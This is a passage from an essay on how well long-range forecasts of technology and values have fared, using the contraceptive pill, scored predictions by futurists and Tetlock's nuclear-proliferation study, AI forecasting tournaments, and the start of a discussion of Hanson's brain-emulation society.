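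The pill fits the pattern fairly well. In the early 1960s, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Long-term impact of birth control access*, Dutch women could get it only as a medicine for regulating the menstrual cycle, with temporary infertility as a supposed side effect. Massachusetts banned the sale of contraceptives to unmarried people until the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1972. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) reports that by 1976, 73% of single American women aged 18 and 19 who had ever used contraception had taken the pill. But Haldane's rule doesn't predict which inventions people will come to accept. Compulsory sterilization was respectable enough in the 1920s for many American states to write it into law, but most people now find it abhorrent.

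Haldane presented his detailed forecasts as an imaginary essay by a rather stupid Cambridge undergraduate of the 2070s. In it, two scientists produce the first child by ectogenesis, the growth of a fetus outside the body, in 1951. The pope condemns the practice in 1960, France produces 60,000 such children a year by 1968, and by the student's day women give birth to fewer than 30% of English children. A small, carefully selected group of men and women are the genetic parents of the next generation. The dated steps were wrong, but Pinteric (2025), in *The Idea of Ectogenesis in Daedalus; or Science and The Future*, notes that Haldane was describing what science could do by 2073, so ectogenesis may still be possible by then.

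Haldane was right about the more general prediction that people would separate sexual love from reproduction. His fictional student says this separation began in the nineteenth century and was completed in the twentieth. A pope did issue a condemnation in 1968, but of the pill rather than ectogenesis. Haldane even expected chemists to synthesize the hormone whose loss brings on menopause, but he wanted it for prolonging women's youth and didn't foresee that similar synthetic hormones would be used in a contraceptive pill.

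Haldane mostly missed changes in what people would want. He assumed that a society able to choose its parents would breed for talent, and imagined election posters reading "Vote for Smith and more musicians". The student doesn't mention women becoming lawyers or marrying later. Haldane wrote that ectogenesis would be intolerable under the existing relations between classes and sexes, but he didn't say what would replace them. He wrote "Frankly I do not know" about the effect of the new physics on manners and morals, and ended by warning that "no beliefs, no values, no institutions are safe".

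The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1929), in *Marriage and Morals*, came closer on sexual ethics. He proposed a new morality for a society in which women were free and contraceptives were common. He thought fear of hell and fear of pregnancy had kept unmarried women chaste, and that both fears were fading. He also thought university life would be better if most students had temporary, childless marriages. In 1940 a New York judge annulled Russell's appointment to teach at City College, partly because of this book. By 1980, an unmarried student couple living together would have surprised few people in New York.

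Russell also expected that nearly everyone would soon either know about birth control or find somebody willing to perform an abortion. He cited Julius Wolf, who estimated that German women had 600,000 abortions a year and thought that abortion had done more than contraception to lower the German birth rate. Seventy years later, economists argued over much the same question about the United States.

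Russell is hard to judge as a forecaster because he was campaigning for the changes he described, and his books may have helped bring them about. Choosing him and Haldane as examples also makes past forecasting look better than it was, since people still read them partly because they were right about some things. Both also made the mistake, common among progressives of their time, of taking eugenics seriously. A forecaster in 1929 might reasonably have expected selective breeding to win general approval before sex outside marriage did.

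*More Power to the Pill* (Bailey, 2006) quotes a bolder forecast by H. G. Wells, who wrote in 1931 that in a hundred years the birth control movement started by Margaret Sanger would be "the most influential of all time". Wells exaggerated, but he was right to pay attention to the movement. In 1950 Sanger persuaded the heiress Katherine McCormick to pay for research on a contraceptive pill. People who already held the new values therefore helped to create the pill, so it can't have been the only cause of those values.

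### The estimates for marriage and careers

The pill spread quickly among married women. By 1965, 41% of those under 30 who used any contraception were taking it. Single women under the age of majority, which was 21 in most states, usually needed a parent's consent to get it. In 1969 an 18-year-old could legally get the pill on her own in only nine states. By 1971 she could in 30, and by 1974 in almost all of them. Goldin and Katz say that states lowered the age of majority mainly because of the Vietnam War, which had led to demands that men old enough to fight should be able to vote. A forecaster in 1960 who knew everything about the pill would still not have known when young single women would get it, because the timing depended largely on the war.

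This accident makes it possible to estimate the pill's effect. If states had changed their laws because their young women already wanted careers, a comparison of states would confuse the effect of the pill with the effect of those wishes. Since most states acted for other reasons, Goldin and Katz could compare women born in different states and years. Suppose the share of women marrying early falls by six points in a state that changes its law and by four in a state that doesn't. The difference, two points, is the estimated effect of the law, provided that the two states would otherwise have followed the same path. With many states and years, the calculation becomes a regression:

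M = α + δ + γP + πA + controls + error.

Here M is 1 if a woman married before age 23 and 0 if she didn't. α stands for everything constant about her state of birth, and δ for everything common to women born in her year. P is 1 if her state let minors get the pill when she was 18, and A measures her access to abortion. The main quantity is γ, the change in the probability of early marriage associated with access to the pill.

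In the 1980 census records of about 60,000 female college graduates, Goldin and Katz found that access to the pill at 18 reduced the share who married before 23 by 2.1 percentage points, and access by 17 reduced it by 3.2 points. That share had fallen from 47.0% of those born in the 1940s to 38.3% of those born between 1950 and 1954. By these estimates, the pill accounts for 24% to 37% of the fall.

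The change in careers was larger and more sudden. Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. But the evidence that the pill caused this change is weaker, because here Goldin and Katz compared whole national birth cohorts. The share of college-educated women working as lawyers or doctors (including dentists and vets) rose by 1.7 percentage points between 1970 and 1990, and the pill could account for 1.2 to 1.6 of those points. But anything else that affected the same cohorts could also explain the rise. Feminism is the obvious alternative, and Goldin and Katz call it the hardest one to assess.

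Their theory explains how choices can change while everybody's preferences stay the same. Suppose a woman who delays marriage to train for a career brings an extra benefit a to the marriage, while waiting makes each partner worse off by λ. She delays if a is greater than λ. The pill lowers λ because the couple no longer have to choose between abstinence and a serious risk of pregnancy. If λ falls from 5 to 3, a woman whose a is 4 now trains as a lawyer, though she wants the same things as before. A forecaster who knew the pill's effect on λ could have predicted the direction of this change without predicting any change in values.

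The same theory doesn't predict whether divorce will rise or fall. Later marriages may be better matched, but women with careers can more easily afford to leave. Goldin and Katz found that cohorts with more access to the pill divorced less. An earlier study by Robert Michael, which tracked the national divorce rate year by year, had linked new contraceptives to the rise in divorce in the 1960s.

### Pill or abortion

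Between 1970 and 1973 abortion also became legal, first in a few states and then in all of them, so many young women gained access to both. Their effects are hard to separate, even in Goldin and Katz's own results. When they measured access to abortion by each state's abortion rate, the estimated effect of the pill shrank to one point and was no longer statistically significant. When they also allowed each state to follow its own long-run trend, the pill's effect returned to 2.3 points and abortion's effect disappeared.

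Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, concluded that the pill fueled the sexual revolution but that access to abortion was what let large numbers of women delay marriage and motherhood. An earlier draft, Myers (2012), *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, describes how she used statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports to establish when each state let minors consent to the pill. Her dates differ from Goldin and Katz's for 27 states. She also distinguished places where abortion was merely legal from those where minors could consent to it themselves.

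With these changes, the pill had little or no effect on early marriage. Legal abortion reduced the share of women who married before 19 by 4.1 percentage points, or by 5.5 where minors could consent. Most of the marriages it prevented would have followed an unplanned pregnancy. Myers suggests that the pill made pregnancy less likely for each sexually active teenager, but that more teenagers had sex. If the number having sex rises by half, for example, and each one's risk falls by a third, the number of pregnancies stays the same.

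The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because the draft's main estimates cover all women and marriage before 19, while Goldin and Katz's cover college graduates and marriage before 23. Abortion could let a woman avoid a shotgun wedding at 18, and the pill could let her put off an ordinary wedding at 22. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR) adds that contraception could matter even if it prevented no births overall. A girl who knows she will be able to decide when to have children may aim for a longer education before she ever needs the pill.

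Later studies of education and earnings have not settled the matter. In *The Opt-In Revolution*, Bailey, Hershbein and Miller estimated that early access to the pill raised women's hourly wages by 8% by age fifty. In *Legal Access to Reproductive Control Technology, Women's Education, and Earnings Approaching Retirement*, Lindo, Pineda-Torres and colleagues found no effect on wages in women's fifties, though women with early access were more likely to hold jobs covered by Social Security in their late twenties and early thirties. The same study estimated that early access added 0.37 years of schooling using one set of legal dates and 0.20 years using Myers's, and even the larger estimate was only marginally significant.

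Deneault (2024), in *Power of the Pill?*, found a problem with the usual regression, which partly compares states that change their laws late with states that have already changed theirs. If a law's effect grows over time, the estimate can be badly wrong, sometimes even in sign. With newer methods that avoid such comparisons, the pill's apparent effect on college completion was no longer robust. Deneault also found that women's education was already following a different trend before legalization in states that legalized abortion early, which undermines comparisons based on abortion laws as well. She doesn't rule out that the pill or legal abortion had an effect.

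The most recent studies again support the view that the pill mattered. *Religious Barriers to Birth Control Access* (Marie and Zwiers, 2025) examines the Netherlands, which made the pill available to minors in 1970. Afterwards, girls from less conservative areas married and had children later and got more education. These effects were absent where many family doctors and pharmacists objected to the pill on religious grounds. This is good evidence, because an unrelated social trend would be unlikely to stop in just those places, though the residents there were presumably more religious too. *The Multigenerational Effects of Legal Access to the Pill on Infant Health* (Noghanibehambari, Slusky and colleagues, 2026) finds that American women who could get the pill as minors postponed early childbearing, which is difficult to reconcile with Myers. These women's daughters got more education and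 had slightly heavier babies.

Economists still disagree about why women married later, despite having census records, fifty states to compare and half a century of hindsight. Someone in 1960 could have predicted later marriage without knowing the reason, by expecting some form of reliable birth control to spread. But a conditional forecast, such as what would happen in a country that allowed the pill and banned abortion, requires knowing how much each contributes to later marriage, and the American estimates range from most of the effect to almost none.

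### How technology changes morals

Later marriage is a change in choices, while the fading of shame about sex before marriage is a change in values. Philosophers of technology call a change in values techno-moral when a technology helps cause it. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), John Danaher and Henrik Skaugen Sætra listed six ways this happens, and the pill illustrates all of them.

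Technology can add options. Before reliable contraception, a married woman might regard her next pregnancy as fate. Once she could prevent it, having a child became a decision that other people could praise or blame. Haldane had described the same process in hygiene, where better knowledge turned resignation to an epidemic from a religious virtue into a punishable offense.

Technology can also change how risky a decision is. Goldin and Katz cite yearly failure rates in typical use of 3% for the pill, 12% for condoms and 20% for diaphragms. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of at least one pregnancy during four years of medical school is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%, with the pill, compared with 40% with condoms and 59% with a diaphragm. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) models parents who weigh the effort of teaching a child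 to abstain against the harm they expect it to prevent. As contraception improves, that harm shrinks, and parents, churches and governments put less effort into making premarital sex shameful. This links the change in risk to a change in values, and a forecaster could have worked out the link beforehand.

The remaining mechanisms concern relationships and perception. Technology can make new relationships possible. American students in the 1950s "went steady" or got engaged partly so that they could sleep together, and the pill let couples do so without such promises. Technology can also change what people expect of each other. When women could prevent or end a pregnancy, some men felt less obliged to marry a pregnant girlfriend, which hurt women who were unwilling to use the pill or have an abortion. It can shift power, as when the pill let women use contraception without their partner's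 cooperation but required them to get a doctor's prescription. Technology can also change how people see a situation. If sex doesn't have to be about having children, one traditional objection to sex between two men or two women becomes much weaker.

These effects also influence one another. As more people marry late, those who wait have more partners to choose from, so even women who never take the pill have a reason to wait.

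The list helps people notice effects they might otherwise overlook, but it doesn't show how strong each will be or which will prevail when they conflict. Almost any moral change that follows an invention would fit at least one of the six. Philip Nickel, Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel made a related criticism in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022), where the pill is one of three historical cases. They argue that accounts of this kind are incomplete explanations because they leave out the stage at which people are unsure what is right and have to find out. If that stage matters, the outcome depends partly on arguments that nobody has made yet, so Popper's problem applies here too.

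### Scenarios and maps of values

Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues responded to this difficulty by writing techno-moral scenarios, stories in which a technology and people's morals change each other over several decades. Marianne Boenink, Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding set out the method in 2010. The writers first describe the existing morality in the area the technology will affect. They then work out which controversies the technology is likely to cause, using arguments that recur about new technologies, such as that they are unnatural or that people will get used to them. Finally, they judge how people might plausibly settle each controversy, and the resulting morality becomes the starting point for the next round.

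A scenario writer in 1955 could have written a fairly good scenario about the pill. Religious objections, reluctant doctors and quarrels over unmarried women were all foreseeable because they had accompanied earlier contraceptives. Most of the mistakes would have come in the third step. The writer would have needed luck to include a change in the age of majority because of a war. Scenarios are supposed to widen people's imagination rather than predict, which is reasonable, but it means that nobody can score their accuracy. A vivid story may also make one future seem likelier than it is.

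Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* (2021) (axiology is the study of value) proposes a broader, systematic study of the values that people and their successors might come to hold. Danaher suggests mapping a space of possible values and asking which parts of it a society could move into, instead of predicting the one set of values it will end up with.

The history of the pill supports this proposal in one respect. Russell had published much of the sexual morality of the 1970s in 1929, so a map of the values proposed at that time could have included it. But the same map would have included selective breeding, which had distinguished supporters and laws in its favor. A map that includes both is of little help to anyone making plans unless it gives some indication of which is more likely.

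In 1929 there was already one reason to think sexual freedom more likely than selective breeding. Contraception gave people something many already wanted, and they could adopt it one couple at a time, whereas selective breeding required most people to give up having children of their own for a public goal. Haldane noticed this difficulty, since his student reports fierce opposition, but he thought the benefits would overcome it.

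### Transformative experience

Forecasters might also hope to learn about future values by asking people what they would want in new circumstances. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to doubt the answers. Some experiences teach people what something is like when they could have learned it in no other way, and some also change what they care about. Paul's fanciful example is becoming a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that they love it, but they are vampires now, and you can't know what it would be like for you. Her realistic example is having a first child. Roughly, she argues as follows:

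1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person has to estimate how good each outcome would be for her.
2. How good it would be to have a child depends largely on what having that child is like.
3. She can't know what that is like until she has the child.
4. Having the child may also change her preferences, so it is unclear whether her present or her later ones should count.
5. So she can't make this choice rationally in the usual way.

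Reliable contraception gave many more women this choice. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. A woman can ask mothers who resemble her, or read surveys of how satisfied parents are. Paul had anticipated this reply, and objects that people who decide by statistics give up deciding from their own point of view, and that an average may not apply to them.

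The objection has some force for the woman but much less for a forecaster. A demographer doesn't need to know what motherhood feels like to predict how many first-time mothers will want a second child, because the choices of earlier mothers are evidence. MacIntyre similarly holds that a friend may predict a decision that the person making it can't. By 1970 forecasters could also learn from plenty of experience with the pill, because married American women had used it for years before most single women could get it. Some of that experience, though, came from people in rather different circumstances.

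The first people to go through a change have no predecessors to survey, so a forecaster has to rely on the nearest comparison. Nobody has yet enlarged a human mind in the way Vinge described, so there is nobody to ask what they came to value afterwards. Once some people have done it, their reports should help forecasters predict what the next ones will want.

The reports may not show whether the change would be good by the standards of people who haven't made it. In 1963, 80% of non-Catholic women at American colleges wanted at least three children, but in 1973 only 29% of college women did. If asked, most of the women of 1973 would probably have said that smaller families were an improvement, but they would have been judging by preferences that most students ten years earlier did not have.

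## Forecasts made decades ahead and how they turned out

Haldane and Russell are a biased sample of past forecasters. A fairer test is to count how many predictions came true in a long list of old ones, including those since forgotten. Several researchers have done this, mostly to learn how reliable long-range forecasts are in general.

Their results also offer some evidence on whether human choices are harder to foresee than technical means. A prediction that engineers will build a supersonic airliner is about a device, while predictions that ordinary passengers will fly in it and that governments will let it fly over their cities are about adoption and a political decision. Most of the studies mix these kinds of prediction, so comparing them requires sorting the predictions again, which can be done only in part with the published data.

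### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with his colleague Anthony Wiener. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in a range of scientific fields to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of them met that standard.

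About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. Albright's explanation is that the technologies behind computing were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, as anyone could see, and continued to do so. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends today.

The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in transport, materials, drugs and ways of life would have expected far more change than happened. Airliners, for example, had been getting faster for decades, but then their speeds stopped rising. Such a person would have expected too little change only in electronics.

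Whether a forecast depended on technical feasibility or on people's choices matters more here than which of Albright's nine fields it belonged to. One of the four best-rated forecasts, "pervasive business use of computers", is about adoption. Three of the four worst-rated failed because nobody found a way to make people hibernate for hours or for months (listed as separate forecasts), or to build a cheap and effective defense against ballistic missiles. The fourth, the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, failed largely because people didn't want the fallout. The United States had already dug an enormous crater in Nevada that way in 1962. Kay gives a milder example from the Hudson Institute's forecasts, automated grocery and department stores, which he called technically feasible in 1998 "but we don't want them". Many shops have since automated at least their checkouts, so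 a refusal of this kind may not last.

These examples show that a forecaster can be right about a device and wrong about what people do with it, but there are too few of them to tell how often this happens. Kahn and Wiener's list also can't show much about moral change, because they set out to list technical innovations.

On the most natural reading, they were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker and concludes that they probably didn't. They followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have accepted odds between five to one against and five to one in favor (probabilities of 17% to 83%). They must therefore have put the hundred main forecasts above 83%.

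The Brier score shows how costly this is. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − x)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a probability of 0.9 and 45 of the hundred arrived, their average score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, which is much worse than answering 50% every time.

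The list may still reflect a good deal of knowledge about the future. Most inventions that someone could imagine in 1967 did not exist by 2000, so getting 45% of such specific forecasts right could be impressive. It is hard to tell without a baseline, and Muehlhauser notes that nobody asked other experts at the time for the odds on the same hundred innovations. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although they wrote as if they were.

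### Three science fiction writers

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had not become famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their nonfiction. In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and worked with contractors to mark hundreds of predictions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky counted only predictions about events at least 30 years ahead.

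Arb also tagged each prediction as being about technology itself, technology and the economy, or technology and culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for those about technology itself. Subtracting the second from the first gives the combined total for economy and culture. The table omits ambiguous cases.

| Writer | Technology itself: correct | Economy and culture: correct |
|---|---|---|
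| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers forecast technology more accurately than what people would do with it. The difference remains if the ambiguous cases, which were left out, are all counted as wrong. The totals then fall to 42% for technology and 31% for what people did with it. This is probably the best evidence in any of these studies that human choices are harder to forecast than devices, though a gap of 12 to 16 points is modest.

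In a 1986 book about life on July 20, 2019, Clarke expected everyday passengers to fly at Mach 2. Concorde already flew that fast when he wrote, but airlines retired it in 2003, largely because too few people would pay enough to cover its running costs. Clarke also expected a huge market in the organs of the dead, because a new drug had made transplants much safer. Surgeons did transplant far more organs, but nearly every country forbids their sale. He was right that almost every American home would have some kind of video player, and that students would write papers on computers and send them to their professors electronically. These technologies gave people an easier way to do something they already did, while the organ market required them to drop a moral objection.

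Arb's tags don't separate adoption from political or moral decisions, and they are not always reliable. One prediction, that thousands of programmers would have to retrain once computers could program computers, was at least partly about jobs, but Arb counted it as pure technology. Arb scored it as wrong for 2019, though the answer might have been different a few years later. The predictions about culture may also have been wilder than the others. One of Clarke's described societies whose members nearly kill themselves to enjoy the sensations of dying, and a low score on guesses like that is weak evidence about how sober ones would do.

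Karnofsky thinks the three did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard. He was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works. This was partly a forecast of what governments would pay for. He was not impressed by Heinlein, who got one right out of the 17 predictions that Arb considered difficult. Karnofsky concludes that past forecasters were often overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He thinks today's forecasts about AI deserve more trust because people have put much more work into them.

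### Strict and lenient judges

In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. By his count, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague or too far in the future to score.

Judges differ widely, even about the same forecaster. Kurzweil's accuracy is often given as 86%. Luu took the predictions that one article had cited to support that figure, read them literally, and arrived at 7%. In another exercise, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky relied on the combined votes, 12% of which were for "true". Luu objected that this total was meaningless because the volunteers had skipped questions as they pleased, and that only three of the 105 predictions had an average rating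 that rounded to "true".

Luu makes similar complaints about Arb's scores. Some of the "correct" predictions only asked questions about the future or predicted that something "may well" happen, so no outcome could have made them wrong. Others predicted that a visible trend would become somewhat more important. Luu also thinks near misses should count as misses. These are good reasons not to take the exact percentages seriously. These problems affect the gap between technology and culture only if the judges were more lenient about one than the other. That is possible, because it is easier to check whether a rocket reached a certain speed than whether leisure became more fun.

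Strict scoring also has drawbacks. It rates someone who is wrong only about the date no higher than someone who is wrong about everything, and it rewards caution. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23, and Luu thinks Caplan did it mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. Such a record shows good judgment, but the method could never be used to predict a large change until that change was nearly certain.

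In one of Luu's examples about human choices, Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would become cheap and inferred that people would have many of them at home. But he hadn't asked what anyone would want the extra lines for.

Jacque Fresco, in *Looking Forward* (1969), argued that one can predict the future by working out what values people will have and then deriving the society they will build. This reverses the usual method and could be a good one. But Fresco didn't say how to work out those values, and assumed that people would come to share his own, including a devotion to the scientific method in every part of life. Luu found that none of Fresco's predictions that had come due were accurate. This is poor evidence that values are unpredictable, because Fresco never really tried to predict them, but it shows how forecasts can go wrong when a forecaster assumes that other people will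 come to agree with him.

Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of one subject, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions right. Luu acknowledges choosing them from memory because they had done well. Their successes suggest that expertise helps, but a fair test would pick the experts before anyone knew how their forecasts turned out.

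### Which countries would get the bomb

The best long-range test of forecasts about political decisions comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied political forecasters since the 1980s. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the last of these forecasts after 2022 in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). They classed forecasters who had worked or published on a subject as experts on it.

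| Forecasts for 25 years ahead | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the change happened | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average probability when it happened | 72% | 37% |
| Experts' average probability when it didn't | 9% | 14% |
| Brier score, experts | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score for always giving the average rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |

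The last row is a demanding baseline because it uses the actual rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups beat it on both subjects. The experts were clearly better than the non-experts on nuclear weapons, but expertise made no difference on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) adds that a policymaker should have preferred the experts' nuclear forecasts whatever probability he or she required before acting.

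Building a nuclear weapon is a choice, so the strong claim that human choices cannot be known is false for at least some decisions over 25 years of ordinary history. Tetlock and colleagues think the experts may have needed to ask only four questions about each country. Did it have an active weapons program? Did it believe its existence was under threat? Could alliances or treaties reassure it? Could sanctions, military strikes or aid persuade it to stop? A yes to the first two and a no to the last two meant a high risk. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

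The four questions work because they concern motives and means that change slowly. A weapons program takes years, leaves visible traces, and usually depends on a government whose fears are well known. A border can move after one war or the collapse of one regime, which may be why the experts on borders had no advantage. If this is right, how predictable a choice is depends more on how many people make it and how steady their reasons are than on whether it is political or technical.

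The study's conditions favored the forecasters, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and the period from 1988 to 2022 was fairly calm. The nuclear result is based on only three countries, two of which count twice because both groups judged them. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could choose only multiples of 10%, so 65% of all their answers were zero.

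A single outcome also can't show which group of forecasters had the better estimate. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. The experts scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007.

Long-range forecasters also tend to underestimate how risk compounds. A law with a 20% chance of repeal in any five years has a 67% chance of repeal within 25. When Tetlock's forecasters gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years, their estimates for longer periods usually rose by less than they should have if the risk stayed constant. The forecasters may have had good reasons to expect the risk to fall, but Tetlock and colleagues suspect that they stayed too close to their first number. People who ask whether a moral rule will survive the century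 may make the same error, because a rule that is likely to survive this decade can still be unlikely to survive ten.

### Why the record is so thin

Muehlhauser looked for more evidence of this kind and found little he could use. His 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, describes a study the organization had commissioned on long-range forecasts, but its results were also hard to learn from. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, and the facts needed to check the precise ones may be hard to find. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were and usually had little to gain from being accurate. Their forecasts also almost always lack a baseline for comparison, as Kahn and Wiener's list does.

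One of the review's sample forecasts, now on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), shows why forecasts should be compared with a simple baseline. It was made in 1980 and put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up 55% from 4.1 billion in 1975. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only about 4% too high, even though it depended on hundreds of millions of couples deciding whether to have another child. But most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, and demographers knew roughly how many children people were having, so a naive extrapolation might have come just as close.

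None of these studies scored a good sample of forecasts about what people would come to think right or wrong. Researchers have preferred questions with clear answers, and "Will people still disapprove of divorce?" has a less clear answer than "Will North Korea test a bomb?" Surveys could provide a clear answer if forecasters predicted, for example, what share of adults will tell a particular pollster in 2050 that divorce is wrong. Until enough such forecasts have come due, nobody can tell from track records whether moral change is more or less predictable than the spread of computers.

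### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI are more recent and more carefully made. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For months, 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity exchanged arguments. They gave probabilities for events up to 2100.

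Most of those forecasts are still impossible to score. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* says that the long-range answers in one such tournament read "more like opinion polls". But in 2025 the institute scored the questions that had come due, and both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 9% chance to the results that AI systems reached by mid-2025 on standard tests of mathematics, 7% to those on general knowledge and 20% to those on understanding long texts. The experts had given 21%, 25% and 44%. AI systems also performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which the superforecasters had given a 2% chance and the experts a 9% chance.

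The forecasters had mostly expected these things to happen, but later. The typical superforecaster expected a gold medal around 2035, and the typical expert around 2030. Misjudging the date is a smaller mistake than failing to imagine that a machine could win one, but it could matter just as much to someone choosing a career in 2022.

AI progress has since left even less time to correct such mistakes. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist weeks. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. A university that reviewed its plans for mathematics teaching every two years could have missed nearly all of this rise, which took fourteen months.

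Misjudging how fast a technology will develop is different from being unable to forecast what people will do with it. Suppose somebody predicted in 2022 that the first AI gold medal would come in 2035, and that universities would change their exams within three years of it. The medal forecast was wrong by ten years. The exam forecast could still be right, because it is conditional on the medal and doesn't depend on the year it comes. The score on a single dated question, such as whether universities will have changed their exams by 2030, couldn't show whether the forecaster had misjudged the technology or the universities. Scoring AI 2027 raises the same problem, because the scenario gives dates for both machine abilities and human decisions.

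Conditional forecasts also become less reliable when technology changes fast enough. If universities normally take five years to agree on a new exam and the machines change completely every year, the rule about how universities behave may no longer hold. None of the scored studies covers such a period. Kahn and Wiener's critics, Arb and Tetlock all examined decades in which institutions had years to adjust to new technology.

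### Machines that forecast

Technology that makes the future harder to predict might also produce better forecasters, though the first results were poor. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus between July and October 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median of the human crowd. Its forecasts about politics, technology companies, epidemics and the war in Ukraine did not differ significantly in accuracy from assigning every question a 50% probability.

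In ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute asks people and AI models the same questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have read the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Many models had already overtaken the general public. The institute projected that the best models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from late 2025 to early 2028. Developers released much stronger models during 2026, so the October 2025 scores probably understate what AI forecasters can do now.

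These scores cover short horizons. ForecastBench has questions about dates from a week to ten years ahead, but the superforecasters answered in July 2024, so the October 2025 comparison could only score forecasts for dates up to about fifteen months ahead. Many of the questions are also about whether a price, a temperature or some other published number will rise. Answering them is useful practice, but it is very different from predicting a change in morals.

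Researchers may not need to wait 25 years for better evidence. They could train a model only on text written before 1967, then ask it for probabilities on Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations and on questions about marriage, religion and law that later surveys can answer. The model might be weak, because much less text survives from before 1967 than today's models learn from. Whoever chose the questions would also already know what had happened. But researchers could score the model's forecasts of both human choices and devices over the same three decades.

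## Robin Hanson's forecast of a society of brain emulations

Robin Hanson, who organized the 1998 debate, made what is probably the most detailed forecast of life after the Singularity. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the wages, marriages, religion and politics of a society in which copies of human minds do almost all the work. According to the publisher's summary, some people say that nobody can know the future after such a disruptive technology, and Hanson "sets out to prove them wrong". Readers can check his reasoning, although nobody can yet test the forecast against events.

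### What Hanson assumes

An emulation, or em, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, someone scans the brain, builds a computer model with the same connections, and runs it on fast hardware. If this works, the em has the memories and habits of the original person. Its owner can copy it whenever they have spare hardware, and can run it faster by paying for more hardware. A kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed, so it lives through about a thousand years in one calendar year.

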